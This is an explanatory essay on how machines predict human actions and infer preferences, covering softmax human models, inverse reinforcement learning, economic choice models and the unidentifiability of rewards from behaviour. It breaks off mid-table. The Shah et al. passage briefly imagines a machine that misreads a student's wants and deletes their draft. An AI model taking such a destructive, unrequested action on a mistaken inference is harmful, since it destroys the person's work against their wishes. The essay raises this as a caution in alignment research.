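# Predicting What People Do and Inferring What They Want

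## What it means to predict an action and to infer a preference

Machines that work around people have to predict what a person will do next and infer what that person wants. Both problems come up in robotics, automated driving and recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts, films or products to show someone). Some researchers see them as nearly a single problem, because people act to get what they want, so anyone who knows what a person wants can work out what they will do. Others think that solving one problem often doesn't solve the other, so engineers should handle them separately.

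A person with limited reach sits at a table with a cup on the left and a phone on the right, and a robot arm is there to help. When the person's hand starts to move, the arm's controller needs to predict where the hand will be over the next second or so, to keep the arm out of the way. It also needs to infer which object the person wants, because sliding the cup closer doesn't help someone who wants the phone. Camera footage will show almost at once whether the prediction was right, but it can't directly show which object the person wanted.

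Robots of roughly this kind exist. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm meant for people with motor impairments. The user steers it with a joystick while software assists, an arrangement usually called shared autonomy. In the paper's example, the user wants a tissue and a cup stands nearby. The software tracks the probability that the user wants each object and moves the arm towards the likelier one.

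How much a robot needs to predict people's actions or infer their intent depends on its job. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) write in their review of the field, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, that shared autonomy mostly requires inferring intent, since the person is already giving the robot commands and there is little separate motion to predict. A robot that has to cross a room full of people mostly needs to predict where they will walk, and its designers rarely try to infer their intent. A robot that welds car parts as a person lays them out benefits from both inferring which stage of the assembly the team has reached and predicting where the next part will go. The reviewers call the boundary between the two tasks blurry, and some of the systems they cover combine them. One estimates the goal and uses it to predict motion,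 while another classifies the motion and infers the goal from that.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Someone who knew a person's full policy would predict that person perfectly, in that they would know the correct probability of every action. They could not improve their predictions by watching the person for longer.

A *reward function* is a numerical stand-in for what a person wants. It gives a score to each situation and action. The one that Liu and colleagues use for their joystick user is about as simple as they come:

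$$R = (\text{distance to the object before} - \text{distance after}) - \lambda \times \text{effort}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the user dislikes effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and we measure effort by the length of the movement, a 10-centimetre movement that brings the arm 8 centimetres closer to the tissue scores 8 − 1 = 7. Most reward functions must also account for time. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, so a step that earns nothing can still be worth taking if it leads to later rewards.

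A *goal*, or intent, is the outcome a person is acting towards now, such as reaching a cup. A *preference* is what a person wants more generally, including what they would want on reflection. Papers use these words inconsistently. Hoffman and colleagues complain that "intention" and "goal" can mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use *planner* to mean the part of a person that connects wants to actions. It turns a reward function into a policy, with every bias and error included. Nobody can observe a planner directly, so a machine has to work with a *human model*, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. A human model gives the probability $P(a \mid s, R)$ that a person with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$.

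By far the most common human model is *noisily rational choice*, also known as Boltzmann or softmax choice. Better actions are more likely, and exponentially so:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves the reward function $R$ from situation $s$, including later rewards. The denominator sums the numerator over all available actions, so the probabilities sum to one. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that they take the best action approaches one. An action better by one unit is $e^\beta$ times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 times at $\beta = 2$.

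The formula takes its Boltzmann name from statistical mechanics, but Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace its use as a model of people to econometrics, where it described choices among a few separate options. They doubt that it suits the continuous paths of a moving hand. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that the formula's errors are random, whereas people err in systematic ways, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains and misjudging very small and very large probabilities.

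### One human model, used in two directions

Given a human model and a list of possible goals, both tasks reduce to short calculations. Write $g$ for a goal and $P(g)$ for its probability before the person moves. (The goal stands in for the reward function: wanting the cup means having a reward function that scores progress towards the cup.) The forecast is an average over the possible goals, in which each goal counts in proportion to its probability:

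$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(a \mid s, g)\, P(g)$$

Inference is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(g \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\, P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\, P(g')}$$

Both formulas use the same human model. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the forecast itself, the probability that the first formula gave to the action that then took place. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used this pair of equations as a theory of how people understand each other. An observer uses a person's actions to revise the probabilities of their possible goals, then averages over those goals to predict the next action. Engineers also use one model for both tasks. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement for the softmax formula, notes that a model of this type predicts behaviour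 when the reward is known and recovers the reward when researchers invert it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, relies on that inversion.

Both sums run only over the goals on the list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stresses how important this is for assistive arms. If the person at the table wants the napkin but the software's list has only a cup and a phone, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between those two.

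Now the numbers. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either object, so the prior probability is 1/2 for each. Suppose also that the hand moves left with probability 0.8 if the person wants the cup and 0.3 if the person wants the phone. (The 0.3 allows for an unsteady hand.) Before any movement, the forecast of a leftward movement is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$$

The hand moves left. By Bayes' rule the probability that the person wants the cup is now

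$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.55} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

and the forecast of another leftward movement becomes

$$\tfrac{8}{11} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{3}{11} \times 0.3 \approx 0.66$$

The estimate of the goal has improved the forecast. If the goal stays the same and each movement depends only on the goal, the calculation simply repeats:

| Movements so far | Probability of the cup | Forecast of a leftward movement next |
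|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One left | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Two left | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Three left | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| One right | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The two columns approach different limits. With enough leftward movements, the probability that the person wants the cup approaches 1, but the forecast of another leftward movement can never exceed 0.8. This is because hand movements are noisy, and even a person who certainly wants the cup moves left only 80% of the time.

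The probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 came from a human model, and a different model would have led to a different conclusion from the same movement. In the softmax formula with $\beta = 1$, they mean that moving left is 1.39 units better than moving right for someone who wants the cup, and 0.85 units worse for someone who wants the phone. Doubling $\beta$ while keeping those differences fixed assumes that the person chooses the better movement more reliably, and it changes the two probabilities to 0.94 and 0.16. One leftward movement then raises the probability that the person wants the cup to 0.86 rather than 0.73. At $\beta = 0$ both probabilities are 0.5, and the movement carries no information about the goal.

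There are also two ways to score a human model. Suppose the person in the example did want the cup. The model's *predictive accuracy*, how well it forecasts actions, is the 0.8 probability it gave to the leftward movement for someone with that goal. Its *inferential accuracy*, how well it infers what the person wants from their actions, is the 0.73 probability it gave to the true goal after the movement. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) defines the two scores this way, multiplying the probabilities over a set of examples in which the true reward function is known.

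### Four claims about keeping the tasks apart

"Prediction and inference are separate tasks" can mean at least four things, and writers often run them together.

- A machine can predict actions without modelling wants. Developers can fit a black-box predictor directly to recorded behaviour, with no goals or beliefs anywhere inside it, and Hoffman and colleagues review many motion forecasters that do without any estimate of a person's inner state.
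- Behaviour alone does not reveal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even complete knowledge of a person's policy leaves the reward function open, since many combinations of planner and reward function yield the same policy.
- The best predictor need not be the best tool for inference. Milli and Dragan show that one human model can beat another on predictive accuracy and lose to it on inferential accuracy.
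- A machine can help without inferring wants. *AvE* (2020) proposes assistants that increase a person's ability to affect their surroundings, whatever the person is trying to do, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version meant to scale to harder problems.

A result that supports one of these claims does not necessarily support another. If a traffic model with no goals in it forecasts lane changes very well, that supports the claim about prediction but leaves open whether anyone could infer what the drivers wanted from the same recordings. Conversely, even if a proof shows that behaviour is compatible with many different wants, an engineer can still assume one plausible set of them and get good forecasts.

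### The goal of the moment and the considered preference

"Wants" in those four claims covers both goals and preferences, which require different evidence. If the person at the table reaches for the phone after resolving that morning to leave it alone during meals, the path of their hand is good evidence of their goal but poor evidence of their preference, meaning what they would endorse on reflection. A robot arm that passes them the phone serves only the goal.

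Baker and colleagues distinguish general preferences, which hold across situations, from the particular goal a person forms in each situation, partly out of those preferences. Their models of agents walking through mazes deal only with the particular goals. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on a website for technical explanations, draws a similar contrast between two projects for people who build machines. In the narrow project, a machine learns that someone is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In the ambitious one, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. According to the essay, the narrow project is fairly tractable, while the ambitious one is hard even to specify.

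The same choice can come from different preferences. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In either case, an assistant could correctly predict that she will pick vegetables again tomorrow. But in the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

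People can also have impulses they would rather not act on. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to control it by buying only small bags, but the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, yet the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Kleinberg et al. have the same worry about using clicks to infer what people want to see online.

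Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things that a machine might try to match, among them *revealed preferences*, which a person's behaviour shows, and *informed preferences*, which the person would have if rational and well informed. He points out that inferring informed preferences from revealed ones requires a correction that observation does not supply. The two kinds therefore need different tests. An experimenter can check a guess about the cup and the phone within a second or two, when the hand closes on one of them. To find out whether the person was glad to have had the phone at dinner, the experimenter would have to ask, probably later.

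## The case that wants explain actions, and so predict them

People who think that prediction and inference belong together usually reason like this:

1. People act to get what they want, given what they believe.
2. Wants mostly stay the same when circumstances change.
3. So anyone who knows a person's wants and beliefs can forecast what that person will do in circumstances nobody has observed yet.
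4. And what a person does is evidence of what they want.

The first two steps are premises and the last two are conclusions. Suppose the person at the table has reached left for the cup ten times, and someone then moves the cup to the right. A predictor that had only counted movements would predict another reach to the left, but one that had worked out that the person wanted the cup would predict a reach to the right.

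Beliefs matter too, since a person who didn't see the cup move will still reach left. The first premise therefore has two unknowns, wants and beliefs, and researchers usually assume one to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys a large body of work that mostly assumes people's beliefs are accurate and infers their wants. It also describes a study of professional tennis that instead assumed servers want to win the game and inferred what they believed about where to aim.

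In *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, Lang (2004) shows how a single assumption can let an observer both predict what someone will do and infer what they want. The observer watches someone move around a small map and assumes that they are following a plan that is best by some standard. An observer who knows the destination can use this assumption to identify the plausible next steps, while one who doesn't can use it to identify the destinations for which every step so far made sense.

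How much the observer can predict depends on how rational the traveller is assumed to be. In Lang's example, the traveller starts at A and wants to reach G. If travellers always take the shortest route, the next stop must be D. If they merely avoid pointless moves, it could be C, D or F, and if they have no preference among routes, it could be anywhere. But if the traveller sets off for B, which is on no sensible route to G, and the theory assumes that people stick to their original plan, the observer has to conclude that the traveller is irrational and can't predict the next stop.

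### Where the argument comes from

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by utility, a quantity in the buyer's head that nobody could measure. In a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, Paul Samuelson proposed to work from the purchases alone. Suppose someone with £10 buys a £10 basket of food when they could have had a different basket for £9, which shows that they prefer the first. If the prices of the two baskets then swap, a consistent buyer won't switch to the second, because they can still afford the first, with £1 to spare. This idea became known as *revealed preference*. It predicts choices at new prices, as the argument promises, but it does so by assuming that the buyer's choices are consistent. Engineers who cite revealed preference are usually looking for the hidden wants that Samuelson meant to do without.

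In work from 1971 onwards, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction he called the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by looking for its best move than by tracing its circuits. Dennett also imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every finger movement a stockbroker made while phoning in an order for shares. They would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. If the phone line went dead, someone who knew what the broker wanted would expect him to find another way to buy the shares.

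Dennett went further and held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. On his view, wants predict actions almost by definition. Someone who thinks wants are something more, such as what a person would endorse on reflection, can use Dennett's procedure without accepting his definition.

Machine learning researchers took up the argument in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which proposed extracting reward functions from behaviour, both to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell thought a reward function often gave "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the expert's policy, which an engineer could copy instead. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, quotes them calling the reward function "the most succinct,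 robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Suppose someone is crossing a floor of 100 squares to reach a door, with four possible steps from each square. Writing down a policy takes 300 numbers, three probabilities for each square (the fourth follows because they sum to one). Writing down the reward function might take only the position of the door and the penalty for each step. If someone then puts a table in the way, many of the 300 numbers will be wrong, but the reward function will still be right.

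The saving depends on assuming that the reward function is simple, though. A reward function that could give any score to any step from any square would take 400 numbers, more than the policy. A reward function also predicts actions only when combined with a map of the floor and an assumption about how the person plans.

In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *An Optimization-Based Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, the roboticist Anca Dragan wrote that robots can't learn to interact with people from scratch because that takes too much data. They need an *inductive bias*, an assumption that narrows the possibilities before any data arrive. Dragan chose to assume that people have intentions and pursue them more or less rationally. Her slides for *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* show people as a small region within the space of all policies. The noisily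 rational formula lets a robot start its search near that region.

In *Der unberechenbare Mensch* ("The unpredictable human"), an essay the Süddeutsche Zeitung printed in German the same spring, Dragan explains what goes wrong without such an assumption. Many robots predict that a person will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction, like a ball rolling across a flat floor. That is often good enough for the robot to stay out of the way. But a driver changing lanes straightens out once the change is complete, and someone walking down a hallway may turn into the bedroom. A robot could instead guard against the worst thing a person might do, but a self-driving car that did this would hardly move. Dragan concludes that robots have to estimate something internal to the person.

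She didn't think predicting intentions was enough, because people also react to the robot. A car that predicts everyone's intentions and then fits in around them can get stuck at a four-way junction. The essay separates this coordination problem from the problem of getting the robot's reward function to match what people want. Her claim that intent helps prediction is about coordination.

Her slides also note that people may depart from the assumption because they are still learning, averse to risk, over-optimistic, unable to plan far ahead or mistaken about how a machine responds to their commands. She handles this by estimating $\beta$, the reliability term in the softmax formula, along with the goal. If a person's movements look like a poor way to reach any goal on the robot's list, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the forecast spreads over more possibilities. The robot then acts more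 cautiously, which is sensible, but it still hasn't identified what the person is doing.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) turned this view into an algorithm. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a slightly later version as the most popular formulation in the field.

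The method begins with *features*, things about a trip that an analyst can count, such as miles of motorway or minutes spent driving. The reward is a weighted sum of them,

$$R = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots$$

and the task is to find the weights $\theta$. Recorded trips give the average total of each feature. The analyst then looks for a policy under which a simulated driver would, on average, run up the same totals as the real ones.

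Many policies would do that, and the method selects the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the rationale in 1957: one should assume no more structure than the data require. If we know only that a commuter takes road A on 90% of days and that there are two other roads, maximum entropy gives each of the others 5%, since the data favour neither.

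The policy that satisfies both demands turns out to be the softmax formula, with $\beta$ set to 1 because the weights absorb it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the expected value $V$ of wherever it leads. $V(s)$ is a softened maximum. It is a little higher than the value of the best option, because having alternatives adds something. Finding the weights takes a loop:

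1. Guess the weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination to get $Q$ and $V$ at every junction, and from those the probability of each turn.
3. Work forwards from the start to get the average feature totals of a driver who follows those probabilities.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the real drivers have more of than the simulated one, and lower the weight of any that they have less of. Then go back to step 2, until the totals agree.

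For a commuter with only two roads, one feature is enough. It equals 1 on days when the commuter takes road A and 0 otherwise. The commuter took A on 90% of the recorded days, so the feature's recorded average is 0.9. With a weight of 0, the simulated commuter takes A half the time, so the simulated average is 0.5, which is 0.4 too low. Adding that shortfall to the weight gives a weight of 0.4 and a forecast of 60%. The next two rounds give weights of 0.70 and 0.93 and forecasts of 67% and 72%. The loop settles at a weight of about 2.2, where the forecast is 90%.

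Rawat and Rust explain that Step 4 is also how a statistician would search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In this method, then, inferring what drivers want just means finding the reward function, among the available candidates, that best predicts what they did. In a later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart and colleagues explicitly reduce modelling behaviour to recovering a utility function (utility is the economists' word for reward) that explains it. This ties inferring wants to predicting actions by construction, so a good forecast can't independently confirm that the inferred wants are the real ones.

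This approach is attractive in practice because one model can be used both to predict actions and to infer goals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained theirs on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn and the route to a known destination, and to infer the destination of a half-finished trip. The model's weights apply to kinds of road, such as motorways or alleys, rather than to particular streets, so it can also make predictions for places where a driver has never been.

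The original version measured the randomness of whole paths, including chance events outside the person's control, which made the simulated person too willing to take risks. The later version, from 2010, corrected this by using *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. The two versions agree on a road map, where a left turn always leads to the same street.

### The same equations in economics

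Economists had developed a similar model about two decades earlier. Daniel McFadden published a softmax model of one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, in a study of when a bus depot's manager replaced engines. Their field, *dynamic discrete choice*, developed separately from inverse reinforcement learning, but Rawat and Rust (the same Rust) show that the two fields' equations are nearly identical under standard assumptions.

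The two approaches explain the equations differently. In the economists' version, the commuter always takes whichever road is best that morning. Each road's utility has one part that the analyst can record and another that only the commuter knows, such as an errand on the way. If the hidden parts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that road A is best. Economists therefore attribute the apparent randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. Maximum-entropy learning, taken literally, assumes that the commuter likes to randomise, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would.

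Both fields started by assuming that people maximise expected reward. The fact that they reached the same formula is therefore a reason to trust the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that people behave that way.

Economists have a clearer account of when inferring wants is worthwhile. A *structural* model infers the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices. A *reduced-form* model summarises the choices and leaves preferences out, much as a black-box predictor does. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that structural models are better for predicting the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust add that reduced-form models can also predict some of those effects if the policy has varied enough in the past.

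Denmark's tax on new cars has long been one of the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so there was little record of how Danes behave when it is low. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and three colleagues (2022) estimated Danes' preferences about cars from how they bought, kept and traded them under the high tax. They then computed what the car market would look like at other rates. According to their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

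Rawat and Rust compare this to crash testing a policy on a computer. The Danish study illustrates well what structural models are for, but it doesn't test the theory, because its forecasts are about taxes that Denmark hadn't tried. It also relies more on the inferred preferences than a traffic forecast would, because it claims that most Danes would be better off. That is a claim about whether people get what they want, and someone could predict car sales perfectly without being able to make it.

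### A toll on road A

A small example shows where the advantage comes from. A commuter chooses between roads A and B and takes A on 90% of days. In the softmax formula, the gap between the two roads' utilities is the logarithm of the odds:

$$U_A - U_B = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The city now puts a toll on road A that is worth 2 units of utility to this commuter. The gap shrinks to 0.2, and the forecast becomes

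$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

A predictor fitted only to past frequencies still gives 90%, because nothing in its data refers to tolls.

The "2 units" carries much of the weight here. The commuter's record doesn't contain that number, since they had never paid a toll. The analyst has to get it from somewhere else, perhaps from how the commuter trades petrol money against time on other trips. The forecast is sensitive to it:

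| Toll's weight in utility | Forecast for road A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 31% |

An analyst who knew only that the weight was between 1 and 3 could forecast only a range, from 31% to 77%. They could be fairly confident that traffic on A would fall, which they couldn't conclude from the frequency count, but they couldn't say by how much.

The forecast also depends on why the commuter sometimes takes road B. Suppose that on one day in ten they drop a child at a school on road B, and that otherwise A is better by 5 units. They would still take A 90% of the time, but a toll worth 2 units would change nothing, because A would still be 3 units better on ordinary days. The softmax forecast of 55% depends on the hidden reasons for taking B varying so that the choice is close on many days. The exact shape of that variation matters less, since replacing the Gumbel distribution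 with a normal one of the same width gives about 57%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to putting the toll and the journey on one scale. They argue that a utility function can't represent values that a person has no common measure for. This may not matter much when someone is weighing a few pounds against a few minutes, but it would matter more for a commuter who refuses on principle to pay for a public road.

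A black-box predictor could also match the structural forecast if it had the right data. From records of commuters on roads with different tolls, it can learn how traffic falls as the price rises, without modelling utility. It would even pick up effects that the softmax formula leaves out, like the school run. In the simulated-driving study summarised in *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, black-box models overtook intent-based ones once they had enough data. So modelling wants helps most when data about the new circumstances are scarce or absent, as in the first week of the first toll.

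This kind of reasoning can show that inferring wants improves the forecast if people choose roughly as the human model assumes, their wants survive the change, and the analyst knows how the change bears on those wants. It can also show why a count of past choices must fail when something new arrives. It can't show how often the three conditions hold, or that the inferred utilities are what people want in any deeper sense, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a wrong one may fit perfectly until circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function is inferred from city driving. If the inference confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city but badly in the countryside, even though modelling wants was supposed to prevent that kind of failure.

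Field experiments can check the conditional, because they change circumstances for one group and not for another. Rawat and Rust cite Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), who studied a school subsidy in Mexico. Todd and Wolpin fitted a structural model to families who had never received a subsidy, and it accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the behaviour of families who did. The families in their data differed in how much a child could earn by working instead of going to school. Todd and Wolpin used those differences to infer how families weighed money against schooling, much as an analyst might use petrol costs to infer how commuters would weigh a toll. Rawat and Rust count this as a case in which the modelling assumptions were at least approximately right. They also warn that such assumptions are hard to verify. An analyst forecasting the first toll has no second group of commuters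 to check them against.

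## What behaviour alone cannot settle about preferences

Each method in the last section relied on an assumption about how people choose, such as that their choices are consistent or noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer without any such assumption if it were given a person's whole policy and the outcome of each action. The policy would let it predict the person perfectly, even in situations that haven't come up yet. They proved that the machine still couldn't rule out any reward function.

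### Any reward function fits any policy

A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$, written $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce $\pi$.

The proof uses a kind of planner that nobody believes people have, but such a planner forecasts every action correctly, so the machine's data cannot rule it out.

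Suppose someone walks past a cake shop every day and never goes in. Perhaps they dislike cake, or perhaps they love it and are on a diet. Armstrong and Mindermann add three explanations that they call degenerate, which would fit any behaviour at all:

| Planner | Reward for walking past | Reward for going in | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | The person wants nothing |
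| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The person wants to walk past, and does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The person would rather go in, and always does the opposite |

Watching the person for longer doesn't rule out the greedy explanation, because it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If the person goes in on their birthday, for example, it gives going in on birthdays a reward of 1.

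The explanations matter once a machine tries to help. If the greedy one is right, it should help the person avoid the shop, and if the anti-greedy one is right, it should steer them through the door. The cost of choosing wrongly is the machine's *regret*, the reward it could have earned for the person minus the reward it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy $\pi$ the machine might follow,

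$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. This is because its regrets under any reward function and that function's negative add up to the gap between the best and worst possible scores, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

For instance, suppose a machine decides each day whether to bring the person a cake. The right decision scores 1 and the wrong one −1, so each wrong decision adds 2 to the machine's regret. A machine that always brings cake has a regret of 2 a day if the person hates it. Bringing cake every other day cuts the worst case to an average of 1 a day, and no plan can guarantee less. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the machine can't use that behaviour to rule out that the person hates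 cake.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is 10,000 bits long. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The greedy explanation needs only the policy's program, a line that gives 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the rest, and a line that chooses the action with the highest number. If those two lines take 100 bits, the greedy explanation is 10,100 bits long, which is close to the minimum.

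"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that the explanation of behaviour most of us would accept is longer than the simplest one, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those buyers would have to include the strength of the effect for each product. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, so any particular account includes judgements that aren't in the behaviour itself.

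This part is a conjecture, and much depends on it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation were the shortest of all, and 100 bits shorter than the greedy one, it would be 2^100 times as probable as the greedy one.

Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and acts on those wants in the opposite way, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer, so favouring simpler explanations hardly helps us tell whether the person wants something or its exact opposite.

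All these lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every rival takes millions of characters. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like choosing the highest number or reversing a sign take little code. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, choosing a language because it makes the sensible explanation short would be assuming the answer.

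Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but mixtures of them could still satisfy the requirement, such as one in which the person is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

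### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the situation to David Hume's claim that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

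In one example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and be calling so that he can enjoy a big win. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

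Looking inside Alice's head might settle the question by showing whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face, but we would need to know which of her thoughts were about cards and which about Bob. In ordinary life we would watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works, but point out that we make many normative assumptions when we interpret what we see.

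The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved.

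A machine that only has to match a human expert can use the most accurate model of the expert. But a perfectly accurate model copies the expert's mistakes too. Paul Christiano was interested in machines that make better decisions than people do, and for that purpose he calls the model of human error "the main affair". To do better than the expert, the machine needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour were mistakes, and fitting the behaviour more closely doesn't identify them.

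Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he concentrated on what would still be missing. He accepted that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn how people turn their preferences into actions instead of assuming it. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributed the student's behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys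 writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

Since the theorem rules out learning the planner from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both their methods assume a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes the person's rewards are known for some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The other method also assumes the person is close to rational. It trains a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

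The people were simulated and moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. Six more were versions of these that also made random errors. Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the available true reward the planner collected.

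On average across all twelve, assuming a perfect planner earned 67% and assuming a noisily rational one earned 80%. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards earned 90%, and learning it alongside the rewards earned 86%. Learning the planner therefore did better than relying on a standard assumption that was often wrong.

The paper's appendix also reports how well each method predicted movements on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for a simulated person who gives in to nearby temptations without seeing them coming:

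| How the machine got its planner | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a network to imitate a perfect planner | 86% | 60% |
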